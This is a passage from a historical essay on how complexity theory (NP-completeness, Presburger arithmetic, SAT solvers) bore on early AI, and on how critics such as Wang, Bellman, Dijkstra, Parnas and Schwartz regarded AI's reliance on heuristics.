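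In his thesis, Olazaran goes further and argues that scientists decide which side is technically superior by ending a controversy, so that superiority can't explain why they ended it. This claim is too strong here. Nobody could have disputed the four inequalities. Only the guess about further layers was open to interpretation, and even there the sceptics had a decent argument, because in 1969 nobody had a good way to train such networks or a computer fast enough to train a large one. Olazaran's dates also suggest that the book confirmed a decline as much as it caused one.

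Research on neural networks declined, while symbolic AI benefited. An essay published by Triple Ampersand (2020), which draws on Olazaran, mentions a common but inaccurate belief that the book led to a decade and a half without any AI research.

### Satisfiability

The theorems about perceptrons did not affect symbolic AI. Two years later Stephen Cook, a young theorist at the University of Toronto, published a theorem that did. *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures* dealt with propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", which is where Newell and Simon had started with the Logic Theorist. Cook had been a student of Hao Wang, whose own program had outperformed the Logic Theorist.

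The central problem is now called satisfiability. Suppose a host has three rules for a dinner party. She must invite Ann or Bob, if she invites Ann she must invite Carol, and she can't invite both Bob and Carol. The problem is to decide whether any guest list satisfies all the rules. Here, inviting only Ann and Carol works. With three potential guests there are only eight possible lists, but with a hundred there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about a thousand billion billion billion. Yet the host can quickly check any one list against the rules.

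Cook proved that any problem whose solutions are quick to check can be turned into a satisfiability problem. His idea was to describe the checking itself in logic:

1. Take a Turing machine that checks proposed solutions to the problem.
2. Introduce a variable for every statement such as "square 7 of the tape contains a 1 at step 12".
3. Write rules that require the machine to start correctly, follow its instructions at every step and finish by accepting the solution.
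4. Leave open the part of the tape on which the proposed solution stands.

Some choice of true and false values satisfies all these rules exactly when the original problem has a solution that would pass the check. The rules are longer than the original problem, but not exponentially longer, so a fast method for satisfiability would give a fast method for every problem of this kind.

In 1972 Richard Karp of the University of California, Berkeley, showed that 21 well-known problems are as hard as satisfiability. They included finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once, scheduling jobs, and colouring a map-like diagram with a given number of colours. He translated satisfiability into one problem, that problem into another, and so on, so a fast method for any of the 21 would solve all the others quickly too. Computer scientists call such problems NP-complete.

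People had spent years looking for fast methods for some of these problems, without knowing that others were working on what was in effect the same problem. Most theorists concluded that no fast method exists. Nobody has proved this yet, so showing that a problem is NP-complete is very strong evidence, but not proof, that it is hard in general.

### Planning, games and reasoning

When AI researchers applied the new theory to their own work, the key problems in planning, learning, reasoning and game playing seemed to be NP-complete or harder. Michael Wooldridge, in a passage that Haigh quotes in Communications of the ACM, writes that they found such problems "everywhere they looked".

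AI researchers wanted general programs. A program that accepts any set of conditions must also accept a host's rules for a dinner party, even if there are a thousand of them, so it has to solve satisfiability as a special case.

Many tasks are probably harder still, because even their solutions are not quick to check. If a planning program describes the world with 50 facts that can each be true or false, there are 2⁵⁰ possible situations, and in the worst case the only plan that works passes through a large share of them. Just reading such a plan would take too long. Similarly, a player who wants to be sure of winning a game needs a response to every move the opponent might make, at every turn.

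| Task | What theorists proved | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a statement follows from others in general logic | No procedure can always do it | 1936 |
| Satisfiability | NP-complete | 1971 |
| Deciding statements about addition | Needs doubly exponential time | 1974 |
| Perfect play in chess, on boards of any size | Needs exponential time | 1981 |
| Finding weights that fit given examples, for a network of three threshold units | NP-complete | 1988 |
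| Rearranging blocks in the fewest moves | At least as hard as the NP-complete problems | 1992 |
| Planning with any list of facts and actions | At least as hard, and probably harder | 1994 |

Most of these results came long after sponsors had lost patience with AI, so they explain the disappointments of the 1970s but cannot have caused them. Some AI researchers had also moved away from pure search before these results appeared. In December 1970, some months before Cook presented his theorem, Minsky and Papert explained in *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* why they were studying knowledge and learning instead of theorem proving or tree searching.

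The result about blocks shows that a problem's difficulty can depend on exactly what is asked. Finding some way to rearrange a set of blocks is easy. You put them all on the table and then build the new stacks from the bottom up, which never takes more than two moves per block. The problem becomes hard only if you insist on the fewest possible moves, which SHRDLU was never asked to find.

### Fischer and Rabin on addition

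One theorem of the period did not depend on any conjecture. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger, a Polish student, had found a procedure that decides whether a statement about the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on is true. It works for any statement that uses addition but not multiplication, together with "and", "or", "not", "for every" and "there is". One such statement is "for every x there is a larger y". *Finite State Automata Binary Decision Diagrams and Presburger Arithmetic* (2009) shows how to write "larger" using only addition: y is larger than x if there is a z such that x + z + 1 = y.

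In 1954 the logician Martin Davis programmed a computer to prove theorems. Its best result was a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even.

Fischer and Rabin (1974), in *Super-exponential Complexity of Presburger Arithmetic*, explained why nobody would get much further with a general procedure. Michael Fischer of MIT and Michael Rabin, an Israeli logician who would share the 1976 Turing Award, considered programs that decide whether statements in Presburger arithmetic are true. They proved that for every such program, and for every sufficiently large n, there is a statement n symbols long on which the program needs at least 2^(2^(αn)) steps. The constant α is at least 0.1, according to Rabin (2013), in *Turing, Church, Gödel, Computability, Complexity and Logic, a Personal View*.

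If α is 0.1, adding ten symbols to the statement squares the number of steps. The formula gives 4 billion steps for 50 symbols, 18 billion billion for 60, and a 78-digit number for 80, which is too many even for much faster computers.

Like Cook's proof, this one describes a computer's run as a statement. The language has no sign for multiplication, but fairly short statements in it can define multiplication for numbers up to an enormous limit. Multiplication then makes it possible to describe a very long run as a statement about numbers. A fast way to decide whether such statements are true would therefore be a shortcut for predicting the result of any such run, and theorists had already proved that no general shortcut exists.

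Fischer and Rabin proved the same kind of bound for the length of proofs. Whatever axioms one chooses, some true statements about addition have no proof short enough for anyone to write down. Even if a program could find the shortest proof without searching through many others, that proof could be too long to read. The bounds are higher for some other simple theories. In a 1974 survey of these results, the theorist Albert Meyer mentions that Fischer and Rabin's bound for statements about multiplication alone has a third level of exponent.

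### Rabin's talk in Stockholm

Rabin had first become interested in the difficulty of computation because of a question from John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI. Rabin recalls in Shasha's *An Interview with Michael Rabin* that in the summer of 1958, when they were both at IBM, McCarthy asked him how returning spies could identify themselves to border guards who might give the password away.

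One answer is to give the spy a random number of 100 digits and the guards only the middle 100 digits of its square. A guard can easily square the spy's number and compare the digits, but an enemy who learns what the guards know would have to find a number whose square has those middle digits, which seems very hard. Rabin wanted to know what "hard" meant here and how to prove it. He could not prove that this puzzle was hard, but he proved that for every function a computer can calculate, there is another that is harder to calculate, whatever program one uses.

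In 1974 Rabin brought the subject back to AI with *Theoretical impediments to artificial intelligence*, a five-page paper (listed in the Hebrew University's records) he presented at an international computing congress in Stockholm. The theorist Richard Lipton was in the audience, and in *How To Carry Fame* (2014) he counts it among the Rabin talks he could still recall in detail decades later.

According to the obituary *Michael Rabin Passed Away on April 14, 2026* (2026), Rabin used to tell his students that David Hilbert and others had hoped for a procedure that could decide mathematical questions, and had thought that people might use it to do mathematics. In the 1930s Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that no such procedure exists for mathematics as a whole. Fischer and Rabin's theorem about addition showed that even where a procedure exists, it may be useless in practice. For AI,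 this meant that a program could not become a good mathematician just by applying a general procedure on ever larger machines.

But these theorems justify the word "impediments", not "impossibility". They show that human-level AI is out of reach only if one assumes that an intelligent machine must solve every case of a problem and always give exactly right answers.

### Hard cases and ordinary cases

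Fischer and Rabin proved that for every large enough length, at least one statement of that length is hard. They did not prove that most statements are hard, or that any of the hard ones would interest anybody. The length has to be large enough because a program could contain a list of the answers to all short statements. Rabin's version of the theorem allows for this by letting the length at which the bound takes effect grow in proportion to the length of the program. For a large program, the theorem may therefore not cover any statement that a person would want to write.

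In *Presburger Arithmetic with Bounded Quantifier Alternation* (1978), Reddy and Loveland reported that interest in Presburger's arithmetic had revived because it was useful for checking computer programs. Proving that a program never reads past the end of a list, for example, requires statements about addition, but these usually don't switch many times between "for every" and "there is". Reddy and Loveland showed that limiting the number of switches removes one level of exponent from the amount of computation required.

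Satisfiability is an even better example, because programs called solvers now handle many satisfiability problems with more than a million variables, even though the number of combinations for a million variables has about 300,000 digits. Davis, Donald Loveland and others developed the basic method in the early 1960s. The solver sets one variable to true, works out what follows, and goes back to try false if it reaches a contradiction.

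In the 1990s researchers added a way for the solver to learn from contradictions. When it reaches one, it identifies the guesses that caused it and adds a rule forbidding that combination. If guesses 3 and 90 are incompatible, the solver never has to rediscover this for each setting of the 86 variables in between. It also uses heuristics to choose the next variable, usually preferring those involved in recent contradictions.

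Chip makers use solvers to check their designs for errors. In 2022 Amazon reported that programs built on these solvers were handling about a billion queries a day, mostly to check whether its customers' security rules would let the wrong people in. Many of those programs also handle statements about addition, in restricted versions of Presburger's arithmetic.

Solvers have settled mathematical questions too. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used one to study whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. They found that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. The solver ruled out all 2⁷⁸²⁵ ways to colour the numbers up to 7,825 in about two days on 800 processors, and its proof took up 200 terabytes.

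None of this contradicts Cook's theorem, and it is still easy to find problems that are too hard for a solver. A solver that can handle a million variables from a chip design may fail on a random problem with fewer than a thousand, because the design has a structure that the solver can exploit and the random problem does not. Solvers can also fail on questions that people find trivial. Anyone can tell by counting that 21 pigeons do not fit into 20 holes if each hole holds one pigeon. But in 1985 Armin Haken proved that the kind of reasoning most solvers use needs exponentially more steps as the number of pigeons grows.

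The solvers are still improving. In 2025 a team at Nvidia had AI agents rewrite the leading programs from the previous year's solver competition, and the new versions beat the human-written programs that won in 2025.

In the 1970s nobody could have known how well this would go. A theorist who heard that a problem was NP-complete had good reason to expect trouble, and there was no theory to predict which cases would be easy. There still isn't a very good one. Training neural networks is another example. By the 1988 theorem, finding weights that fit a given set of examples is NP-complete even for three threshold units. Researchers still routinely train networks with hundreds of billions of weights, because they only need weights that work well, not the best ones.

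### Exact answers

Rabin himself became the leading advocate of giving up certainty. While visiting MIT in 1975, he studied Gary Miller's test for prime numbers, which was fast but depended on an unproved conjecture. Rabin removed the need for the conjecture by using random choices. His test picks a random number and uses it in a calculation that can show the tested number is not prime. If the tested number is not prime, at least three in four choices will reveal it, so the chance that 20 random choices all miss it is less than one in a trillion.

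When he presented the test at Carnegie Mellon in 1976, most of the people who came up to him afterwards thought it was beautiful but too specialised to matter much. In his later interview with Shasha, he estimated that between a third and a half of the papers at the main theory conferences were about algorithms that use random choices.

Some problems stay hard even when errors are allowed. Testing for primes was never one of the NP-complete problems, and in the 1990s theorists proved that for many of those problems, getting close to the best answer is as hard as finding it. But few of the things people want from an intelligent machine have a single exact answer. A translation or a medical diagnosis can be useful without being perfect.

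### People have the same limits

In *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science* (1988), the philosopher Christopher Cherniak applied the theorists' way of thinking to the human mind. He considered the common philosophical assumption that a rational person's beliefs are all consistent. He imagined checking beliefs for consistency by trying every combination of true and false on an ideal computer that tests each one in the time light takes to cross a proton. If the computer had started at the big bang, it would not yet have finished checking 138 independent beliefs. Cherniak estimated that a human mind contains millions of items.

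The calculation overstates the difficulty, because checking every combination is a very slow method, and a modern solver can often check far larger sets in seconds. Still, nobody has a method that is fast for all sets of beliefs, and there is no evidence that brains have one. Cherniak concluded that a mind has to rely on "quick-and-dirty" procedures, which are fast enough to be useful but sometimes give wrong answers or none.

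The main weakness in using these theorems against human-level AI is that if NP-completeness ruled it out, it would rule out human intelligence too. People plan holidays, play chess and prove theorems, although the general versions of these tasks are intractable. They manage because they deal with ordinary cases, accept solutions that are good enough and make mistakes.

Simon had been arguing since the 1950s that people settle for satisfactory choices because they can't calculate the best ones, and he and Newell used heuristics for the same reason. The theorems therefore did not refute their programs, which had never come with a guarantee. But the theorems did count against the hope that one general method, such as the General Problem Solver's, would efficiently solve every problem that could be stated in its language. They also meant that defenders of heuristics could show that a heuristic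 worked only by trying it on realistic problems, and in the early 1970s they had few such successes.

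## How did theoretical computer scientists regard AI, and why?

Several eminent people in computing wrote about AI with open scorn between the late 1950s and the 1980s. Few were theoretical computer scientists in the narrow sense of people who prove theorems about algorithms. The critics included a logician, an applied mathematician and a software engineer. Some founders of complexity theory were on good terms with AI researchers. The most common complaint was that AI researchers used heuristics where mathematics would have worked better. Critics first raised it about the Logic Theorist, the program that made heuristics famous.

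### How the Logic Theorist searched

Newell, Shaw and Simon ran the Logic Theorist on JOHNNIAC, a computer at the RAND Corporation. They gave it the first 52 theorems of *Principia Mathematica* to prove from the book's axioms. One of these, number 2.45, is that if "P or Q" is false, then P is false. Most of the others are about as obvious, but a logician still has to derive them step by step.

The program worked backwards from the theorem it was trying to prove, its goal, and had three main methods:

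1. It looked for an axiom or known theorem that would turn into the goal if it replaced some of the letters. If it found one, the proof was complete.
2. It looked for a known theorem of the form "if A, then B" in which B matched the goal. It then made A its new goal.
3. If the goal was "if A, then C" and it knew that "if A, then B", it made "if B, then C" its new goal.

Many known theorems might match a goal, so the program limited its search to those that resembled the goal, for example in the number of letters they contained.

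Number 2.45 has a short proof of this kind. It starts from the theorem that if A implies B, then not-B implies not-A. Substituting P for A and "P or Q" for B turns the second half of this theorem into the goal. The first half becomes P implies "P or Q", which is an earlier theorem in the book. The Logic Theorist took 12 minutes to prove number 2.45. It failed to prove number 2.31, which moves the brackets in "P or (Q or R)", after 23 minutes.

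### Hao Wang's programs

The logician Hao Wang spent the summer of 1958 at an IBM laboratory in Poughkeepsie, New York, writing programs to prove the same theorems as the Logic Theorist. He thought its designers had made the job harder than necessary. To prove B, their program often had to find a suitable A from which B follows, and A can be a statement of any length. In the 1930s the logicians Jacques Herbrand and Gerhard Gentzen had found ways to write proofs without this step. Every line of such a proof consists of parts of the theorem, so a program can find the proof by taking the theorem apart.

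Wang's program wrote statements on either side of an arrow. A line is correct if at least one statement on the right is true whenever all those on the left are. At each step, the program took the first "not", "and", "or" or "if" in the line and removed it by a fixed rule. One rule turned "not P" on one side into P on the other. Another split "P or Q" on the right into P and Q. Number 2.45 gives four lines:

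1. not (P or Q) → not P
2. → not P, (P or Q)
3. P → (P or Q)
4. P → P, Q

The last line contains only letters, and P appears on both sides, so the line is correct. If no letter had appeared on both sides, the theorem would have been false, and the line would have given a counterexample. The program always finishes, because every step removes one of the connecting words and a theorem has a finite number of them.

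Wang (1960), in *Toward Mechanical Mathematics*, compared his results with the published ones for the Logic Theorist.

| | Logic Theorist on JOHNNIAC | Wang's program on an IBM 704 |
|---|---|---|
| The 52 theorems | 38 proved | All proved, in less than 5 minutes |
| Number 2.45 | 12 minutes | 3 seconds |
| Number 2.31 | Failed after 23 minutes | 6 seconds |

Wang's computer spent most of its time reading in the theorems and printing the proofs. The calculation for theorem 2.45 took less than a quarter of a second, almost 3,000 times less than the Logic Theorist's 12 minutes. Wang's IBM 704 was the faster machine, but by nowhere near that much. His program also proved all of the more than 200 theorems in the book's first five chapters, with less than three minutes of calculation. Another program he wrote, for theorems that contain "every" and "some", proved 139 out of 158 in about an hour.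 In 1960 The Harvard Crimson's *Mathematician Cites Limits of Computers* reported that a computer had proved 376 of the book's theorems for him in nine minutes, although it had taken him seven hours to put them into code.

"There is no need to kill a chicken with a butcher's knife," Wang wrote, and added that Newell, Shaw and Simon had failed to kill even the chicken. They had defended heuristics by arguing that an automatic procedure would take thousands of years to prove theorem 2.45. But their procedure generated possible proofs one after another until it reached the right one, and Wang thought it "hardly just" to compare heuristics with such an inefficient method. He also distrusted the word "heuristic" because it suggested the art of discovery but often meant only a method that might not work. He proposed the "less inspiring" word "strategy" instead.

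### Were they trying to do the same thing?

Newell and Simon could reply that they wanted to find out how people think, not to find the fastest method. Simon regarded a program like the Logic Theorist as a psychological theory. He told Gigerenzer and Goldstein, in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, that such programs were as much theories as the differential equations of physics. A student who is learning logic tries things, gets stuck and tries something else. Wang's program does none of this, so a psychologist can learn little about the student from its speed.

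Logicians were still discussing the difference half a century later. When someone asked on a mailing list whether anyone had checked *Principia* by computer, the complexity theorist Stephen Cook, Wang's former student, recommended Wang's paper (Cook, 2011, *Has Principia Mathematica been formally verified?*). Martin Davis, another pioneer of computer proof, pointed out that Wang's program, unlike the Logic Theorist, did not look for proofs in the style of the book. He remembered Wang as "quite critical" of the Logic Theorist's approach. A third contributor thought Wang and his rivals simply had different objectives.

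This defence works if the Logic Theorist is judged as psychology, but Newell, Shaw and Simon had also claimed that heuristics were more efficient than automatic procedures, and Wang had shown that for these theorems they were not. Simon and Newell's prediction that a computer would soon prove an important new theorem was also about efficiency, since nobody would care whether the computer had found the proof in a human way. They had even submitted a paper to the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* with the Logic Theorist as a co-author, but the journal rejected it. Professional logicians had little reason to be interested in a slow proof of a trivial theorem, even if the program had found it the way a human would.

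Wang's victory was also narrower than the running times suggest. Some of his rules turn one line into two, and the program has to check both. With a long theorem this can happen repeatedly, so the work can grow exponentially. *Principia* was an easier test than anyone had realised, because its theorems are short and, as Wang discovered to his surprise, all those with "every" and "some" belong to a class that a fairly simple procedure can decide. He accepted that strategies would be necessary in number theory, where no general method exists, but objected to using them where there is a good one.

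Wang expected his kind of work to lead to computer proofs of difficult new theorems "in the not too remote future", and he wanted computers to fill in the gaps in textbook proofs. But when he had a program invent its own theorems, the results disappointed him. The program generated and tested about 14,000 statements in an hour and kept about 1,000 as worthwhile theorems, but most of them were trivial. He had no good way to tell a computer which theorems were interesting.

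### Bellman's letter about the predictions

Richard Bellman, an applied mathematician at RAND, had objected even earlier. He was famous for dynamic programming, a way to make a long series of decisions by solving smaller problems first and combining their solutions. The journal that had published Simon and Newell's four ten-year predictions received his letter on 20 March 1958, four months after Simon's speech. Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism* (2019) reprints part of the letter.

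Bellman (1958), in *Letter to the Editor—On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell*, advised anyone who wants to become an honoured prophet in their own time to follow the "Principle of Optimism" and never make negative predictions. The name was a joke about his own work, since dynamic programming rests on what he called the principle of optimality.

Bellman responded more seriously to Simon and Newell's claim that machines could already think, learn and create. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, he saw mysticism in this claim and called it "irresponsible" to apply such words to machines without carefully explaining them.

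Simon and Newell (1958), in *Letter to the Editor—Reply*, summed up Bellman's charges as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist" and promised to answer all three. They defended their vocabulary, saying they had not explained the words because the words meant "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans". This stated their belief clearly but did not give Bellman what he wanted, because there was no agreed definition of human thinking that a mathematician could have checked a program against.

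Bellman knew better than most people why the predictions were risky. He had recently coined the phrase "curse of dimensionality" for the way the number of possibilities in a problem multiplies with each added variable. But he did not dismiss the whole subject, and in 1978 he published an introduction to AI. His letter is good evidence that a leading mathematician found the predictions ridiculous as soon as they appeared, but not of what theoretical computer scientists thought, because their field hardly existed in 1958.

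### Dijkstra's insults

The rudest critic was Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 1972. He had invented important algorithms but was not a complexity theorist. He mainly campaigned for programmers to prove their programs correct instead of running them to see what happened.

In September 1980 Dijkstra went to a week of lectures on AI in Newcastle upon Tyne, partly because he did not know the subject. He judged the speakers one by one in *Trip report E.W.Dijkstra, Newcastle-upon-Tyne, 1-5 Sep. 1980* (1980). He most enjoyed J Strother Moore on computer proofs, and found a man from IBM who talked about programming robots "an absolute delight". He called a lecturer on computer vision "a punishment". After hearing Patrick Winston, the head of MIT's AI laboratory, he wondered whether AI's greatest achievement of the past decade was to have become more verbose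 and more superficial. He concluded that theorem proving and program manipulation seemed sound science and practical robotics seemed sound engineering, but that the rest was neither.

Dijkstra admitted that the seminar had "confirmed all my prejudices". He was also rude about cartoons on slides, bad handwriting and the word "real", so some of his contempt was just his usual manner.

The following February, Dijkstra (1981) gave his reasons in *A somewhat open letter to Nils J. Nilsson*. Nilsson, an AI researcher, had asked for his opinion of the field. Dijkstra respected theorem proving because a formal proof is a solid result. He thought that work on games and pattern recognition had taught people nothing about using their own minds. He especially disliked describing machines as if they were people and people as if they were machines, and called appeals to this analogy "typically medieval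 thinking". He later compared the question of whether machines can think to the question of whether submarines can swim.

His most interesting objection was to heuristics. Researchers judged a heuristic by whether it worked in practice, so he considered the search for better ones "an opportunistic game" and saw no reason why it should ever converge. A theorist can prove that one algorithm is always faster than another on large problems, or that no faster one is possible, which settles the question. Tests can't settle which heuristic is better in the same way, because the one that does best on this year's problems may do worse on next year's.

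Dijkstra also predicted, in writing to Nilsson, that improvements in search heuristics would have very little significance outside AI. But Nilsson had helped to invent A* by adding a heuristic to Dijkstra's own route-finding algorithm, and programmers now use A* widely, including in computer games and logistics.

He ended by calling computing science "a (cruelly) hard science". He wrote that he had never thought of AI, "in all its softness", as a branch of it.

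These documents show what Dijkstra thought in 1980 and 1981, after the period of the great predictions. The word "prejudices" suggests that he had held a low opinion of AI for some time, but his earlier writing on it is mild. *Trip report E.W.Dijkstra, Edinburgh and Newcastle* (Dijkstra, 1974) describes a morning he spent at Edinburgh's Department of Machine Intelligence a year after the Lighthill report. He found the discussion "somewhat erratic" and attributed this to the university having scattered its computing groups all over the town.

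### Parnas and the professors at Carnegie

David Parnas, one of the founders of software engineering, learned about AI as a student at Carnegie from some of the people who had started it. More than fifty years later he described the experience in *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a column in Communications of the ACM. His teachers in physics, electrical engineering and mathematics had insisted on definitions and analysis. His AI teachers were clever, but their attitude to programming was "Try it and fix it". One early thesis at Carnegie defined a heuristic program as one that "does not always get the right answer".

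He thinks this is dangerous in a computer. A person who follows a rule of thumb will usually notice when it recommends something stupid, but a computer carries out the recommendation. He says that "heuristic programming is untrustworthy programming" except when a problem has several acceptable answers and the heuristic only chooses among them, or when the heuristic speeds up a search that will in any case either find a solution or establish that none exists.

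This rule is sensible for software that controls an aircraft but strict for research. The Logic Theorist broke it because the program could stop without finding a proof or showing that none existed. But every proof it found was correct, and its failures could do no harm.

Parnas gives an example of how far apart the two sides were. As a new professor, he asked several famous colleagues how to recognise a good topic for a doctoral thesis. Newell and Robert Floyd, who worked on algorithms and the theory of programming, each described a good thesis and a bad one, and Newell's example of a good thesis was Floyd's example of a bad one. It described an AI program that could take the grammar of a programming language and write a parser, a program that works out the structure of statements in that language. Newell liked it because it showed AI solving a practical problem. Floyd objected that nobody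 could tell him which grammars the program could handle, and that he could prove it handled fewer than methods mathematicians already had. Wang had made the same kind of complaint about the Logic Theorist.

In 1967, Parnas helped examine a thesis that Simon had supervised. The student had written a program that answered typed questions about drawings, such as whether there was a triangle inside a rectangle. It worked well when the student demonstrated it, but when Parnas tried it himself, he repeatedly found drawings and questions that made it fail. He told Simon that the system did not work, and Simon replied, "The system was not designed for antagonistic users."

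According to Parnas, Alan Perlis, the first winner of the Turing Award and a colleague of Newell and Simon, called AI researchers "illusionists" and thought of them as stage magicians rather than scientists. Parnas saw some of the events in these stories himself, but he published the stories half a century later to support an argument against AI, when Floyd, Newell, Simon and Perlis were all dead. He reports everyone's contempt for AI second-hand except his own.

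### Schwartz at DARPA

Jacob Schwartz was the critic with the most power over AI. He was a distinguished mathematician who founded the computer science department at New York University and did important theoretical work on algorithms. In the early 1980s he and Micha Sharir analysed the "piano movers' problem", which is to decide whether an object of a given shape can be moved past a set of obstacles. They found a general procedure and proved that it works. Robots have to solve this kind of problem, so Schwartz had reason to think that mathematics could solve some of AI's problems.

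Schwartz published the technical report *The Limits of Artificial Intelligence* in 1986 and took charge of DARPA's computing office the next year. According to Pamela McCorduck's history of AI, he dismissed expert systems as clever programming and severely cut the field's funding. McCarthy disagreed with him about what was holding AI back. Schwartz mainly blamed the combinatorial explosion and expected robots to improve mostly through better conventional algorithms. McCarthy thought the harder problem was how to represent what a robot needs to know about ordinary objects. He did agree that AI researchers had no excuse for ignoring useful mathematics, as some early work on computer vision had done.

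Schwartz is the best example of a theorist whose low opinion of AI had practical consequences. But he made his cuts in the late 1980s, when expert systems were disappointing their buyers and DARPA's self-driving vehicle was failing. An administrator who was not a theorist might well have made the same cuts.

### How theory gained prestige

By then theoretical computer science had overtaken AI as the most prestigious part of the discipline. Four of the eleven people who won the Turing Award in its first ten years, from 1966 to 1975, were AI researchers. None of the 22 winners in the next eighteen years was. These are the nine whom Thomas Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, counts as theorists:

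| Year | Winners | Known for |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Michael Rabin and Dana Scott | Theory of simple abstract machines |
| 1982 | Stephen Cook | NP-completeness |
| 1985 | Richard Karp | NP-completeness and algorithms |
| 1986 | John Hopcroft and Robert Tarjan | Design and analysis of algorithms |
| 1991 | Robin Milner | Theory of programming languages and of programs that run at the same time |
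| 1993 | Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns | Founding complexity theory |

At their earlier rate, AI researchers would have won eight of the 22 awards, but they won none. Although the numbers are small, the difference is hard to explain by chance.

It is less clear that contempt was the cause. The other 13 awards went to people who had worked on programming languages, operating systems, databases, hardware, graphics and numerical methods, so AI had lost ground to nearly every other field of computing, not only to theory. Several of the theorists won for old work (Rabin and Scott's paper appeared in 1959, and Hartmanis and Stearns's in 1965), so the committees were partly recognizing a subject that few people had noticed at the time.

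Haigh suggests another reason for theory's rise. Computer science was new and needed to look respectable beside mathematics and physics. Numerical analysis, the study of accurate calculation, was mathematical enough, but it mostly served other sciences and was drifting out of computer science departments. The theory of algorithms was just as rigorous, and it belonged to computer scientists alone. AI had once given the discipline its grandest ambition, but by the late 1970s NP-completeness was a better way to win respect, because it was a deep discovery that a sceptical mathematician could check.

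### What the critics objected to

Of these critics, only Bellman emphasized the predictions. Wang wrote before any of the ten-year deadlines had passed, and he was criticizing a method. Dijkstra wrote more than a decade after the predictions for 1967 had failed, but he didn't mention them in either of his attacks. Parnas objected to a different kind of overclaiming, demonstrations that made programs look cleverer than they were. Wang, Floyd and Dijkstra would probably have said much the same if Simon had never predicted anything.

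The lack of guarantees mattered more to theoretical computer scientists. Floyd wanted to know which grammars the parser program could handle, and Parnas wanted to know when a program would fail. Dijkstra wanted the search for better methods to produce results.

This reflected a disagreement about what counts as a result. When Simon defended his student's program against Parnas, he presumably thought it had shown how a machine could connect language with pictures, and that its mistakes could be fixed in later work. Parnas thought a program that gave wrong answers had shown nothing. The disagreement extended beyond AI. Dijkstra once told David Wheeler, a Cambridge computer pioneer, that for ten years he had taught programming in a language he had deliberately never put on a computer. Wheeler asked how he knew whether a program worked. The question astonished Dijkstra so much that he wondered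 whether Wheeler was joking.

Parnas tells a story about a German psychologist who, like the mathematicians, found AI's methods loose. The psychologist asked Minsky and Papert how to translate "artificial intelligence", and they suggested he attend a conference. He came back with "natürliche Dummheit", natural stupidity. Psychologists had learned not to trust people's accounts of how they solve problems, but AI researchers were asking chess players how they chose their moves and writing programs based on the answers.

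Rivalry for posts and money is the motive with the least evidence. Such rivalry would have been natural, since ARPA gave a few AI laboratories far more money than most computer scientists could hope to get, and Parnas did complain that attempts to imitate people often waste public money. But ARPA also funded theory at MIT, and theorists needed little equipment, so they seldom competed with AI laboratories for the same kind of grant. The two groups did compete for professorships and students, but it would take departmental records or private letters to show whether this competition made theorists dislike AI.

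### Was the contempt general?

Some eminent people's own writings are strong evidence that they despised much of AI, but there is little evidence that theoretical computer scientists in general did in the 1960s and 1970s.

| Critic | Field | Date of the criticism | Who recorded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman | Applied mathematics | 1958 | Bellman |
| Wang | Logic | 1960 | Wang |
| Floyd | Algorithms and programming theory | 1960s | Parnas, decades later |
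| Perlis | Programming languages | Unknown | Parnas, decades later |
| Dijkstra | Algorithms and programming | 1980 and 1981 | Dijkstra |
| Schwartz | Mathematics and algorithms | Late 1980s | Schwartz and historians |
| Parnas | Software engineering | Published in 2017, about the 1960s | Parnas |

Of the seven, only Floyd, Dijkstra and Schwartz come close to being theoretical computer scientists. Floyd criticised one thesis, and the other two wrote in the 1980s. None of the seven helped found complexity theory. Its founders may have said worse things in private or in interviews, so their absence here does not prove that they had no contempt for AI, but it would be wrong to quote Dijkstra as their spokesman.

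Some of the best-known theorists, including Rabin, Blum and Knuth, had friendly connections with McCarthy or Minsky. In 1975 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published Knuth and Ronald Moore's mathematical analysis of alpha-beta search, the standard way for chess programs to skip moves that cannot affect the result. They probably would not have done this work if they had thought the field worthless.

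Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist of a later generation known for his work on quantum computing, directly denied that theorists look down on practitioners. A roboticist named Jon Groff had written to him to complain that people in computer science who like to think about things disdain those who do them. Groff wanted to ask famous theorists how many working systems they had built. In *Do theoretical computer scientists despise practitioners?*, Aaronson answered that this was as unfair as asking a star programmer whether she had ever proved a theorem. He wrote that theorists who cannot build robots are usually busy or lazy, not disdainful, and that some may respect practical people all the more because they have tried the work themselves and found it hard. He added that this was partly why he had become a theorist.

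Aaronson told the story in more detail on the Manifold podcast, in an episode titled *Scott Aaronson*. As an undergraduate at Cornell in the late 1990s, he worked mostly with AI researchers and spent two years programming for the university's robot football team. The team won the world championship twice, but he hated the deadlines and having other people depend on his code. When his teammates had an idea for the goalkeeper, he would suggest proving that the problem was NP-complete. A few weeks later he would come back with a proof and learn that they had switched to a completely different approach and no longer cared. When he applied to graduate schools, AI researchers showed more interest in him than theorists did. A machine-learning professor recruited him to Berkeley in 2000, and he spent a year in that field before moving to quantum computing.

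Aaronson was born in 1981, so he has no first-hand knowledge of the 1970s, and he is a theorist himself, so he is not the best judge of whether theorists are arrogant. Some commenters on his post disagreed with him. One was sure from his own experience that the bias existed. Another had seen scorn on both sides, from brilliant people with doctorates who could not program and from brilliant programmers who avoided mathematics. A third, who had written his thesis on methods for proving that systems behave correctly, said that his engineering colleagues considered him a theoretician, while his friends in complexity theory considered him "a very applied guy".

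## Did the lack of theorems make AI unscientific?

Wang, Floyd, Parnas and Dijkstra criticized different programs, but taken together their complaints apply to most of early AI. A researcher would write a program and show that it worked on examples he had chosen, without proving which other problems it could solve. Researchers seldom ran rival programs on the same problems, because each laboratory had its own problems and often its own programming language. Readers therefore could not tell whether a program contained a general method or a collection of tricks that happened to fit the examples.

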